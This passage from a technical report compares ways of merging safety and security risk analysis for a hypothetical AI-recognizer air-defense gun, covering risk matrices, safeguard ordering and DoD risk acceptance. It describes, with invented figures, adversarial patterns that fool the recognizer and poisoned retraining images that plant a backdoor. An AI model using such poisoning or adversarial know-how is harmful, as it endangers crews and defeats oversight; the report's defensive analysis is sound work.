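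Connecting the levels proved difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guide word at different levels, but acknowledge that experts may use different words for the same problem. They also sketch a network of probabilities to link threats, causes and remedies, but they use illustrative numbers and describe applying the network in practice as an open challenge. For the gun, HILLS might help a team discover poisoned images but wouldn't let them calculate how much the poisoning adds to the probability of H1.

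### A European list for military AI

The TAID Working Group of the European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation within the European Union, put accidents and attacks into one checklist in a risk annex to *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025). The annex's 18 entries are arranged by stage of a system's life, with a separate group for risks that involve people and organizations. Each entry describes the possible damage, the qualities to measure and the remedies.

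The three entries on attacks cover altered inputs, poisoned training data, and what the group calls oracle attacks, in which someone extracts information from a model or replaces it with another. The other entries include unrepresentative data, rare situations, hardware failures, and operators who lose skills by relying on the AI.

The remedies come from a shared set of 16, so program staff can see where one measure might address both an accident and an attack. For example, the group recommends monitoring a deployed model for both gradual changes in its surroundings and altered inputs. It also lists careful data collection as a remedy for both gaps in the data and poisoning, although the specific checks differ.

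The annex gives no severity or likelihood scores and has no procedure for tracing a risk to a particular injury. The group wrote that people still need to develop rules for setting risk levels based on a model's autonomy and the likelihood and severity of hazards. A weapons program could use the list to check whether it had missed anything, but would need another method to find out whether an altered image could make the gun fire.

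### One merged analysis or two linked ones

In a merged analysis, one team studies accidents and attacks in the same model. In a linked analysis, safety engineers and security testers keep their own models and exchange results.

In principle, a merged analysis makes shared causes and conflicts easier to see. Suppose the designers add a radio-operated emergency stop to protect maintainers from H3. An intruder could use it to disable the gun during a drone attack, which would cause H2. If separate teams handled safety and security, the safety team might approve the stop because it protects people, while the security team might never learn of it.

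In 1999, Eames and Moffett argued against merging safety and security analysis. According to Torkildson and colleagues, Eames and Moffett feared that merging would reduce developers' understanding of the system and prevent a thorough analysis of either safety or security. They also warned that it could hide the conflicts between safety and security requirements that it was supposed to settle. For example, a single requirement for a "reliable stop function" could hide that the safety engineer wants the emergency stop to work for anyone who presses it, while the security tester wants it to reject strangers.

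Safety and security analyses also call for different expertise, which is another reason to keep them separate. Pekaric and colleagues consider it much easier for safety experts to draw fault trees and security experts to draw attack trees than for people to build large combined trees by hand. Their software then joins the separate trees.

Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly of the University of York also favored linking safety and security work over merging it. Under their Safety-Security Assurance Framework, the two groups keep their own processes and expertise but exchange the information each needs at agreed synchronization points. A gun program might set these points when it completes the hazard list, when a red team reports a finding, and after each retraining. At the first of these, the safety engineer could list the safeguards that the analysis treats as independent, and the security tester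 could reply that two of them run on the same computer.

The exchange has to include the conditions behind the results. If the red team reports only that its pattern deceives the recognizer 40% of the time, the safety engineer might combine that figure with an approval rate from quiet days and underestimate the danger by a factor of 20, as in the earlier calculation. A merged team could make the same mistake, but it would be more likely to include someone who knew that the attack took place on a busy day.

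The argument against merging safety and security analyses is strongest for the detailed search for causes, because a safety engineer may know little about poisoned data and a security tester may know little about gun mounts. It is weaker for the first steps of STPA, because both groups need to know what the gun must not do and who controls it.

### How well the methods compare

Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues observed in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (2021) that only a few empirical studies had compared joint methods. The most carefully controlled comparison among the studies discussed here, by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, covers only safety. They trained 21 students in STPA, FMEA and fault trees, then divided them into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft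 collision-avoidance system.

| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements, even after allowing for the extra time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, but they calculated it as each method's share of the total from all three methods, so it doesn't show what fraction of the real dangers the students found. Each group submitted one list per task, so the comparison is based on nine lists. The students also had only two hours per task, and those using STPA may have run out of time.

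Torkildson and colleagues compared joint methods on a three-meter model of an autonomous cargo ship. They used FMVEA first, then STPA with STPA-Sec, and finally CHASSIS, in which analysts describe how people use a system and how that use could go wrong or invite an attack. FMVEA mostly revealed problems with single components. STPA was better at finding dangerous interactions, and CHASSIS was better at finding operations carried out in the wrong order.

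FMVEA also seemed to take the least work. Drawing the control structure for STPA took 30 hours, while the first three activities of FMVEA together took 18 hours. But the researchers knew the boat better each time they started a new method, which may have helped them find more hazards with the later methods. With only one boat and one research team, they could not separate the effect of the method from that of practice.

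The same problem affects their follow-up, *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019), which combined STPA-Sec with other security methods to analyze the same boat. A diagram of data flows revealed five more threats, mostly missing encryption between components. Misuse cases, which describe how someone might abuse a function, revealed two. Attack trees and a business-process diagram revealed one each, and a model of social relationships revealed none.

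They also reported finding more safety risks when they analyzed security before safety. However, they had already analyzed the boat with safety first, so the second look may have helped. The extra findings were requirements for secure communication, which would matter for an intruder in the gun's computer but not for a pattern on a helicopter, since encryption doesn't change what the camera sees.

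*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* summarizes Wei and Madnick's comparison of STPA-Sec and CHASSIS on wireless software updates for cars. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, but CHASSIS was better suited to following information throughout its life cycle. That could be an important advantage for a recognizer that the army retrains on field images.

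### Gaps in the methods

Kolb and colleagues reviewed 14 model-based methods published up to 2020. Half combined fault trees with attack trees. None added a new element to represent how safety and security affect each other, or a new measure of that interaction. The researchers concluded that the interaction was still poorly understood.

The comparison covered four kinds of relationship between safety and security: they may depend on each other, reinforce each other, conflict or have no effect on each other. Only five methods, including attack-fault trees, could represent all four. The case studies were much smaller than a model of a real air-defense gun would need to be. The largest attack-fault tree had 24 gates, and the two STPA-style examples had 6 and 10 components.

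Later work has addressed some of these gaps. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method calculates the full trade-off between an attacker's costs and the probability of success, which the survey had found missing. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) models defenses in the same tree as attacks and faults. Neither method estimates how often an enemy will attempt an attack.

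Pekaric and colleagues used software to automate part of the work of building the trees. In their laboratory example, safety experts draw a fault tree by hand for a drone that might crash into a person. One cause is lost control messages, which can result from a poor connection or from an attacker flooding the drone's software with traffic. The analysis software adds attack branches using the system's components, its data flows and public databases of known vulnerabilities, and then calculates probabilities. It can repeat the analysis when the drone's configuration changes.

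The method takes its attack probabilities from a public score that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a known software flaw. It doesn't model particular attackers by default, partly because an inaccurate profile could create a false sense of security. This is practical for widely used software, but it would leave a large gap for the gun. Databases of known flaws might include one in the screen's operating system, but they wouldn't contain a pattern that fools one army's recognizer, and a score based on ordinary computer crime wouldn't predict what an enemy does in a war.

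None of these comparisons tested the methods on a weapon's learned recognizer. A program could do so by planting known weaknesses, including a poisoned model and a shared computer, in a design like the gun's. Several teams that hadn't seen the design would each analyze it with a different method. The program could then count how many of the planted weaknesses each team found, a count the existing studies can't provide.

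## Why safety engineers and security testers rank the same hazards differently

A joint analysis can give the safety engineer and the security tester the same list of hazards and causes, but they may still disagree about which to fix first. Some of the disagreement is over facts about the weapon and its enemy. The rest comes from the scales they use to rank hazards, and would remain even if they agreed on the facts.

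### How a security tester might grade a risk

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is for staff who secure AI systems, including AI in weapons. It matches attacks from ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI, to stages of a system's life and to standard security controls. For example, it recommends controlling access to the training environment and monitoring training to protect against poisoned training data.

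The guide's main text has no scale for rating likelihood and impact, and the department lets each of its organizations set its own tolerance for risk. The officials who authorize a system on cybersecurity grounds are "not responsible for model performance", although they should consider performance figures in their decisions. If low sun makes the gun's recognizer confuse helicopters with drones, someone other than these officials is mainly responsible for dealing with it. The department wrote the guide for its Risk Management Framework and announced a replacement for that framework two months later.

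A tester who needs a scale could use the one in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30). NIST wrote the guide for federal systems other than national security systems, a category that includes computers built into weapons, but the officials responsible for those systems can approve its use.

The tester first grades how likely an enemy is to attempt the attack within a stated period, such as six months, and then how likely an attempt is to cause harm. This table combines the two grades into an overall likelihood.

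| Likelihood of harm if attempted | Attempt: Very High | Attempt: High | Attempt: Moderate | Attempt: Low | Attempt: Very Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very High | Very High | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | Very High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very Low |
| Very Low | Low | Low | Low | Very Low | Very Low |

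A second table combines the overall likelihood with the impact to give a risk level. When the overall likelihood is High or Very High, the risk level equals the impact level.

| Impact | Likelihood High or above | Likelihood Moderate | Likelihood Low | Likelihood Very Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very High | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very Low |
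| Low | Low | Low | Low | Very Low |
| Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |

Impact is High if the attack could have one severe or catastrophic effect, such as a death or the loss of a primary function, and Very High if it could have several. Impact is Low if the organization could still perform its primary functions, but noticeably less well.

### The gun's five hazards on both scales

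All the inputs here are invented. The safety engineer counts only accidents, in expected fatal mishaps per gun lifetime, so every graded hazard is Catastrophic. The tester considers 200 guns on a six-month wartime deployment and grades only the effect on the mission, using these assumptions:

- H1: An enemy agent puts a pattern on a friendly helicopter. The gun fires on it in 8% of attempts (0.4 × 0.2), and commanders then order all the guns to hold fire.
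- H2: The enemy marks its drones with a pattern that hides 30% of them, which leaves the troops exposed.
- H3: An intruder makes a gun swing during maintenance and hits someone in 10% of attempts. That gun is out of use for a week.
- H4: The enemy slips images into a retraining batch. In 97% of attempts this plants a working backdoor, which lets the enemy make every gun fail at a moment of its choosing.
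- H5: The enemy sends false radar signals, and in 50% of attempts the operators can no longer defend the base.

NIST also provides scores from 0 to 100, where 5 to 20 is Low, 21 to 79 is Moderate and 96 or more is Very High. The table treats a chance of 8% as a score of 8. This is a simplification, because NIST doesn't define its scores as probabilities.

| Hazard | Fatal accidents per gun lifetime | MIL-STD-882E risk | Likelihood of an attempt | Harm if attempted | Overall likelihood | Mission impact | Security risk |
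|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: friendly aircraft labeled hostile | 0.005 | 1C, High | Moderate | Low | Low | High | Low |
| H2: hostile drone missed | Not logged | None | Very High | Moderate | High | High | High |
| H3: gun moves near maintainers | 0.0002 | 1D, Serious | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| H4: hidden failure after retraining | 0.000004 | 1D, Serious | Low | Very High | Moderate | Very High | High |
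| H5: false tracks flood the operator | 0.0000005 | 1E, Medium | High | Moderate | Moderate | High | Moderate |

The safety engineer would start with H1, which the tester ranks last, tied with H3. The tester would start with H2 or H4, and H2 isn't on the safety engineer's list. The scores are invented, so they show how such a disagreement could arise but are not evidence of how often it happens on real programs.

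### Where the disagreement is real

**Losses.** A missed drone defeats the purpose of the gun, so the tester takes H2 seriously. The safety engineer may consider it a performance problem and leave it out of the hazard tracking system. The Department of Defense states that it doesn't intend MIL-STD-882E to make safety staff responsible for managing hazards in other disciplines, which gives some support for leaving H2 out.

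H3 ranks low for security mainly because the tester thinks an attack is unlikely. An enemy who could control the gun's movements would probably have better uses for that access than injuring a maintainer. The safety engineer doesn't have to consider this, because a safety switch can stick whether or not an enemy is interested in it. The tester also rated the impact Low, because the maintainer's death would hardly affect the mission. NIST's scale does include deaths, but if the tester counted this one, the impact would rise to High and the security risk would still be Low.

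**Likelihood.** The safety engineer's 0.005 is a rate. NIST defines likelihood as a score that assessors assign using evidence, experience and expert judgment, and says this is not likelihood in the statistical sense. For attacks, assessors consider the enemy's intent, capability and choice of targets. They can't rely much on past frequencies because attackers adapt to safeguards, which NIST calls threat shifting.

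"Occasional" for accidental H1 and "Low" for an attack that causes it could therefore both be right, because they estimate different quantities. The safety engineer and the tester would disagree if, for example, one expected ten attempts across the fleet and the other expected none.

Safety engineers and security testers assume different operating conditions. The engineer averages over a gun's whole life, which may be mostly storage and training, while the tester considers its use in war. Suppose the fleet serves for 20 years and faces ten attempted attacks, all during one six-month deployment. The rate of attempts during that deployment is 40 times the lifetime average, and the operators are more hurried.

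MIL-STD-882E defines both the risk over a system's life and an "event risk" for a particular configuration during a particular event, such as a test or the first delivery to units. Wartime deployment isn't among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive. A program could grade H1 separately for a deployment, so that the safety engineer and the tester would at least be considering the same period.

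Security testers and safety engineers need different evidence. A red team that makes a gun turn toward a helicopter marked with a pattern has proved that the attack is possible, but the safety engineer needs to know how often it works. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. If the team tried 50 patterns and reported the one that worked, the result is even weaker evidence of the rate.

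Security testers have reason to care less about how often an attack succeeds. NIST's scale for the relevance of an attack runs from "possible" (a somewhat credible source has described it) to "confirmed" (the organization has seen it), and no grade requires a count of attempts. This is sensible for a flaw in ordinary software, where one working exploit may work on every copy, but less so for a printed pattern, whose effect depends on distance, light and the operator.

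Testers can also overestimate a hazard by measuring how often an attack fools the recognizer instead of how often the gun fires. The pattern fools the recognizer in 40% of attempts, but the gun fires in only 8%. If the tester entered 40%, the harm grade for H1 and the security risk would both rise to Moderate. Safety engineers can underestimate a hazard by treating years without an accident as evidence that an attack would fail.

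### Where the matrices create the disagreement

Putting the same facts through both scales can show whether a disagreement is real. For accidents, NIST uses yearly frequency instead of the likelihood of an attempt. At 0.005 fatal H1 accidents per gun lifetime, 200 guns with a 20-year life should have one such accident in 20 years, which NIST grades as Very Low because it is rarer than once in ten years. Even if the accident is certain to cause harm, the overall likelihood is Low, and with a High impact the risk is Low.

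The accidental route to H1 is therefore rated High on the safety matrix and Low on the security scale, even though both ratings use the same facts. Much of the gap in the H1 row may come from the scales, so it doesn't necessarily mean that one of the program's specialists has missed something.

The Remote level spans a thousandfold range of probabilities, so two hazards in the safety column can share a rating even when one is far more likely than the other. H3 and accidental H4 are both rated Serious, although H3 is 50 times as likely to kill someone. Accidental H4 is only eight times as likely to kill someone as H5, which is rated Medium. *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a 2005 presentation by McAllister and Turner from the Air Force and the weapons maker Raytheon, explains that a committee chose the numbers. There weren't enough levels to continue in steps of ten, so the scale jumped from 10⁻³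 to 10⁻⁶. The 10⁻⁶ figure came from munitions work, where one in a million had seemed unapproachable.

The NIST tables can rate a successful attempt as more likely than an attempt, which is impossible for real probabilities. The tester thinks an attempt at H4 is unlikely (Low) but would almost certainly succeed, and the table combines these into an overall likelihood of Moderate. If the overall likelihood stayed at Low, the security risk of H4 would be Moderate instead of High.

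### When a matrix ranks worse than chance

In 2008 Tony Cox showed that a risk matrix can be worse than a coin toss at ranking hazards. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his example, which uses a matrix with two levels of severity and two of frequency. A hazard is rated High if both are high, Low if both are low, and Medium otherwise. Its true risk is severity multiplied by frequency.

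Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and the matrix divides each at 0.5. Suppose also that worse harms are rarer, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity. Three hazards on that line would be:

| Severity | Frequency | Matrix grade | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

Every hazard on the line that the matrix grades Medium has a lower true risk than every hazard it grades Low. Whenever the matrix gives two of these hazards different grades, it therefore ranks them in the wrong order, while ranking them at random would be right half the time.

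The result depends on severity and frequency being negatively correlated and on their product being the right measure of risk. Cox, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, accepted that matrices can be very useful when the two are positively correlated, but warned that negative correlation may be common in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues also expect negative correlation, because people work hardest to make the worst events rare.

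The researchers looked for cases where the matrix graded a smaller risk above a larger one, using Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.81, but whenever two real infections received different grades, the riskier one received the higher grade. To produce a reversal, the researchers had to add four artificial infections from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix graded two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, as Medium, but graded a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as Low. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

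Another of Cox's examples, retold in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), used MIL-STD-882C, an older edition of the military standard. One system leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency grade. The small leak would then be rated Medium and the large one High, although the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

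Cox also proposed rules for designing better matrices, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out. At a minimum, every hazard in the top category should have a higher risk than every hazard in the bottom one. This requires at least three categories, and no cell in the top category may share an edge with a cell in the bottom one. No matrix can always give equal risks the same grade, because lines of equal risk are curved and cell edges are straight.

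For financial losses, the MIL-STD-882E matrix meets this minimum if a program uses the example probabilities. The smallest High risk is an expected loss of $10,000 per gun lifetime, and the largest Low risk is just under $1,000. The levels in between are less reliable:

- A $10 million loss with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is Serious, and the expected loss is $20.
- A $90,000 loss with a rate of 9 × 10⁻³ is Low, and the expected loss is $810.

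An official might reasonably worry more about the first, since a single huge loss can be harder to absorb. But the overlap is possible because Remote covers such a wide range of probabilities. If Remote went no lower than 10⁻⁴, the smallest Serious risk would be $1,000, and no Low risk would exceed it.

Cox's worst case can't arise in the gun's safety column, because every hazard graded there is Catastrophic and only the frequency varies. It is more likely in a complete hazard log, where minor injuries such as bruised hands are common and deaths are rare. Attacks may partly reverse this pattern, because an enemy has more reason to attempt the ones that do the most damage.

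### Four rules for settling a dispute

A program could settle disputes over ranking by taking the higher of the two levels, converting all scores to one scale, ordering hazards by severity and then by how likely an attempted attack is to succeed, or keeping both scores under one hazard number. The table applies each rule to the gun, treating NIST's Moderate as equal to Medium.

| Hazard | Higher level | One scale: expected deaths per gun lifetime | Severity, then success | Both scores: safety / security |
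|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | High | 0.024 | 5th | High / Low |
| H2 | High | 0.6 | 3rd | Not logged / High |
| H3 | Serious | 0.0002 | 4th | Serious / Low |
| H4 | High | 0.0008 | 1st | Serious / High |
| H5 | Medium | No figure | 2nd | Medium / Moderate |

#### Taking the higher level

This rule is quick, and it keeps either specialist from downgrading the other's concern. But it rates three of the five hazards High, for three different reasons, without ranking them. Also, when one matrix rates a hazard too high, the rule keeps that rating. H4 is High only because of the oddity in NIST's table, and would otherwise be Serious. The rule works better for choosing which hazards to examine further than for deciding which to fix first.

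#### Converting to one scale

Guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows a single matrix for different kinds of loss if people can express them all in common terms, such as money. The table uses deaths and includes both accidents and attacks:

- H1 has 0.006 fatal mishaps per gun lifetime, assuming 0.05 attempts, and each kills four people.
- H2 assumes that a gun faces 20 drones in its life, that 30% get past, and that one in ten of those kills someone.
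- H3 counts only accidents, since an attack seems unlikely.
- H4 uses the earlier backdoor example, a 1 in 500 chance of 80 deaths, spread over 200 guns. Accidents add almost nothing.

This is the only one of the four rules that shows how far apart the hazards are. H1 causes 120 times as many expected deaths as H3, although they are just one level apart on the safety matrix. But the order depends on forecasts of war. H2 outranks H1 only if the average gun faces more than 0.8 drones over its lifetime, and many guns may never face one. H5 has no figure until someone decides how many deaths to equate with a day without air defense.

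Converting labels instead of quantities avoids these judgments but loses information. The Arnold test complex merges the standard's Medium and Low risk levels. The Department of the Air Force has a squadron commander or director approve both there, with a review every three years unless the system changes, so two rather different risks may get the same attention for a long time. The categories may also have little scientific basis. An article on risk management in the petroleum magazine JPT reports that no scientific method exists for designing a matrix's ranges, and that most of the papers examined had colored the cells inconsistently.

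#### Ordering by severity and then by success

All five hazards could kill someone, if a missed drone counts as potentially fatal, so their order depends entirely on how often an attempt succeeds. H1 ranks last, although it has the most frequent fatal accidents, which the rule doesn't count. Like any score that assumes an attempt, the rule also leaves out whether anyone will attempt the attack.

The ranking also depends on how success is defined. The 97% for H4 is the chance of planting a working backdoor, while the 8% for H1 is the chance that the gun fires. If success means that an attempt kills someone, the earlier figures are 0.02 for H1 and 0.01 for H4, so H1 moves above H4. The rule could help a red team choose which attacks to study, provided the team measures success at the same point for each, but a program shouldn't use it to divide its safety budget.

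#### Keeping both scores

NIST allows an organization to express risk as several values instead of one. Listing the safety and security scores under one hazard number would show the deciding official that H1 is mainly an accident problem and H4 mainly an attack problem, which need different fixes. H2 would also get a hazard number, even if it never counts as a mishap, and someone would have to explain why it has no safety score.

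The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't rank the hazards. An official who can afford only one fix must still choose between a hazard rated "High / Low" and one rated "Serious / High", and may trust the more familiar column.

Keeping both scores still seems the best default, because it is the only rule that doesn't discard a specialist's judgment. But each score needs more than a label. The entry for H1 should record the period, operating conditions and number of trials behind each score, as well as the figure per attempt and the threshold attempt rate suggested earlier. The official could then see that the two specialists don't contradict each other.

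## Choosing safeguards and accepting the risk that remains

An official who has both scores for H1 still has to choose between paying for another safeguard and accepting the risk as it stands.

### The order of safeguards

MIL-STD-882E lists five kinds of safeguard in decreasing order of effectiveness. A program should remove the hazard if it can. Otherwise it works down the list until the risk is as low as cost, schedule and performance allow.

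| Kind of safeguard | Example for H1 | What an attacker might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by choosing another design | Replace the gun with a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link | Nothing, since there are no rounds to hit a helicopter |
| Alter the design to reduce the risk | Let the recognizer label an object hostile only if camera and radar agree | Fool both sensors |
| Add an engineered feature or device | Block firing on anything too large or too fast to be a small drone | Break into the computer that runs the check |
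| Add a warning device | Sound an alarm when an aircraft gives a valid friendly reply | Jam the reply, so that no alarm sounds |
| Use signs, procedures, training or protective equipment | Train operators to look through a plain optical sight before approving | Attack when operators are in a hurry |

The jammer would move H1 to the Eliminated level, but it could disrupt a helicopter's own radios, which would be a new hazard. It also wouldn't stop a drone that flies without a radio link. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the Department of Defense advises programs not to rely on the last row alone, so training can't be the only safeguard against H1.

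The order works fairly well against attackers too, because the safeguards near the top depend less on a person noticing something in time. Software is the main exception. A software firing block ranks above a trained operator with an optical sight, but an intruder could switch off the block on every gun at once and couldn't disable the sights that way. The standard already requires weapon programs to check that each safeguard works. For a learned component, that check should include what an attacker would have to do to defeat the safeguard.

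### How safety and security measures affect each other

Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and colleagues described four relations between safety and security measures, the same four that Kolb and colleagues used to compare joint methods.

- **Conditional dependence:** one measure works only if the other does. The radar check protects a helicopter only as long as nobody has altered the check's software.
- **Reinforcement:** a measure taken for one purpose also serves the other. Confirming that the gun has loaded the approved parameter file catches both a storage fault and an intruder's changes.
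- **Antagonism:** the measures conflict. An emergency stop that anyone can press is good for maintainers and also convenient for a saboteur.
- **Independence:** neither affects the other. A guard rail around the mount has nothing to do with the encryption of maintenance schedules.

Conditional dependence is easy to overlook because nothing appears to be wrong. An engineer who credits the radar check with stopping 99 helicopters in 100 is also assuming that the computer is secure, and the figure no longer holds if it isn't. Antagonism between safety and security measures requires a choice, and the gun has at least three cases of it.

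### A gun that stops when it is unsure

Suppose the designers make the gun hold fire whenever the recognizer's confidence in a label falls below a set limit. In this example, whose figures are invented, the rule prevents 90% of the firings that ordinary mislabeling would cause. Fatal mishaps through the accidental route to H1 then fall from 0.005 to 0.0005 per gun lifetime, which lowers that route's risk level from High to Serious. In tests with ordinary drones, the gun wrongly holds fire on only one drone in 20.

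An enemy can exploit the rule, because it is easier to make a recognizer unsure than to make it wrong. In Du and colleagues' field tests, some patches lowered a detector's confidence without hiding the car. Suppose the rule raises the share of patterned drones that get past the gun from 30% to 60%. If the gun faces 20 of them and one in ten of those that get past kills one person, the rule adds 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6 expected deaths.

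With four people in each helicopter, the rule prevents 0.0045 × 4 = 0.018 expected deaths from H1. If the gun faces more than 0.6 patterned drones on average over its life, the rule leads to more expected deaths than it prevents. For a gun used only on a peaceful training range, the rule is a clear improvement. If the program treats H2 as a performance problem and leaves it out of the hazard tracking system, the records will include only the rule's benefit.

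The effect of this safeguard depends on what "stop" means. If the gun shuts down until a technician resets it, one patterned drone could disarm it for the rest of a raid. If it holds fire only on the doubtful object, the enemy has to make every drone look doubtful. A third option is to let the operator decide about the doubtful object using the optical sight. The operator may not have time for this, so crews would need to try it under pressure before relying on it.

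The right response also depends on the gun's mode. During maintenance, the gun should freeze at the first doubt, as H3 requires, and this doesn't reduce air defense. In combat, freezing is a weakness because it interrupts air defense. The designers can give each mode its own rule, provided an intruder can't switch the gun into maintenance mode during an attack.

### Training the recognizer to resist attacks

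In adversarial training, developers create inputs designed to fool the model and train it to label them correctly. This often makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, partly because it learns not to use clues that are informative but easy to falsify.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) measured this drawback on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) got much better results on the same photographs with larger models and many synthetic training images.

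| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (2018) | 95% | 4% |
| Adversarial (2018) | 87% | 46% |
| Adversarial (2024) | 94% | 74% |

The two studies used different attacks, so their results in the last column are only roughly comparable. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90% no matter how much computing power developers used.

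The attacks in these experiments change every pixel slightly, unlike a printed pattern on a helicopter. The ARMOR defense addresses a threat closer to the one the gun faces, although it used random patches instead of designed attacks. It reduced ordinary detection only slightly on sharp images but greatly in blurred video, and accidents are already more likely in poor conditions. A program that measured this loss only on clear images would probably underestimate it.

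Suppose adversarial training for the gun cuts the pattern's success rate from 40% to 10% but raises the ordinary mislabeling rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. The risk of H1 by accident then rises from 0.005 to 0.0075 fatal mishaps per gun lifetime, and the risk of H1 by attack falls from 0.02 to 0.005 per attempt.

| Expected attempts per gun lifetime | H1 total with ordinary training | H1 total with adversarial training |
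|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0060 | 0.0078 |
| 0.17 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 |

Adversarial training is worthwhile only if the program expects more than about one attempt for every six guns. Below that rate, it kills more friendly crews than it saves. The safety engineer and the security tester could prefer different recognizers and both be right, because they have different conditions in mind. The program could keep both versions and load the resistant one for a war, but it would need safety evidence for both and a reliable way to know which one each gun was running.

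### A security update that outruns its safety evidence

Suppose a security tester finds a flaw in the operating system of the computer that runs the gun's two automatic firing checks. The supplier has a fix, but the safety evidence covers the old version, and repeating the tests would take three months.

If intruders using the flaw would cause 0.0001 fatal mishaps per gun per month, waiting three months for the tests would cause 0.0003 per gun. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that the fix breaks one of the checks, and a broken check would cause 0.002 fatal mishaps per gun before the tests revealed it, installing the fix at once would cause 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004 per gun. Waiting would then be more than seven times as dangerous. If intrusions were ten times rarer, waiting would cause 0.00003 per gun and would be slightly safer.

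These averages leave out two things. A bad fix would reach every gun at the same time, so the army might install each fix on a few guns first. Attackers can also study a released fix to find the flaw, which makes a long wait more dangerous than it was before the release.

The program can sometimes avoid the choice. It could disconnect the guns from the network during the tests, if crews can manage without the connection. Better still, the designers could put the firing checks on a separate computer, with a small amount of software that seldom changes. Engineers could then fix the display and network software without invalidating the evidence that the checks work.

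The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (DoDI 8510.01, 2022) covers decisions to withhold or delay a fix when the delay would significantly affect a fielded system's ability to survive. Acquisition offices must coordinate these decisions with the sponsors of the system's requirements, the official who authorizes the system on cybersecurity grounds, and the service's cyber forces. The list doesn't include the safety engineer, who may have requested the delay. Under MIL-STD-882E, a software change that raises the risk of a mishap requires a new risk acceptance. One official may object to the delay and another to the change, so a program would benefit from deciding in advance who resolves such disagreements.

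### Who accepts the remaining risk

The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition sets no upper limit on risk, but a program needs approval from a more senior official to accept a higher level.

The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E refers readers to DoDI 5000.02 for the names of these authorities. According to GlobalSpec's summary, Change 1 instead cites the "applicable" instruction in the 5000 series. The assignments are now in the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering.

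| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative concur? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who is a service's top buying official, or the executive for the whole department | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | No |

In a joint program, the authorities who accept risk come from the lead service. The program manager reports risks and risk acceptances at technical reviews, and officials who decide whether to field a weapon must consider every Serious and High risk.

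A guess about how often an enemy will attempt an attack can determine who must sign to accept the risk. If the accidental route to H1 were a hundred times rarer, for example, the risk level would be High above roughly 0.05 expected attempts per gun lifetime and Serious below that. A program manager who wants to avoid taking H1 to the service's acquisition executive therefore has a reason to guess low. If intelligence staff can't say which side of the threshold is more likely, it seems safer to send the decision to the higher authority.

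The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that programs record each departure from its safety practices, and that the appropriate risk acceptance authority review and approve any risk the departure adds. The guide covers unmanned systems and the gun has a crew, but the gun's program could treat a skipped security measure the same way. For instance, if the army decided not to check the origin of field images, whoever accepted H4 would have to approve that specific decision.

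Weapon safety boards examine the evidence before an official signs to accept the risk. DoDI 5000.69, reissued in August 2023, governs joint reviews of weapons and lasers, so that services using the same weapon don't each have to start from the beginning. The services also have their own boards, such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. A board can question an analysis and recommend changes, but the official still decides whether to accept the risk. The board also can't weigh an attack that the program has left out of the hazard analysis.

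### The separate cybersecurity decision

A different person, the authorizing official, decides whether the gun's computers may operate. The Department of Defense requires its components, such as the Army, to appoint an authorizing official for every system and to run only systems with a current authorization to operate. The official must be a government employee with expertise in the technology. Programs must supply the results of cybersecurity tests.

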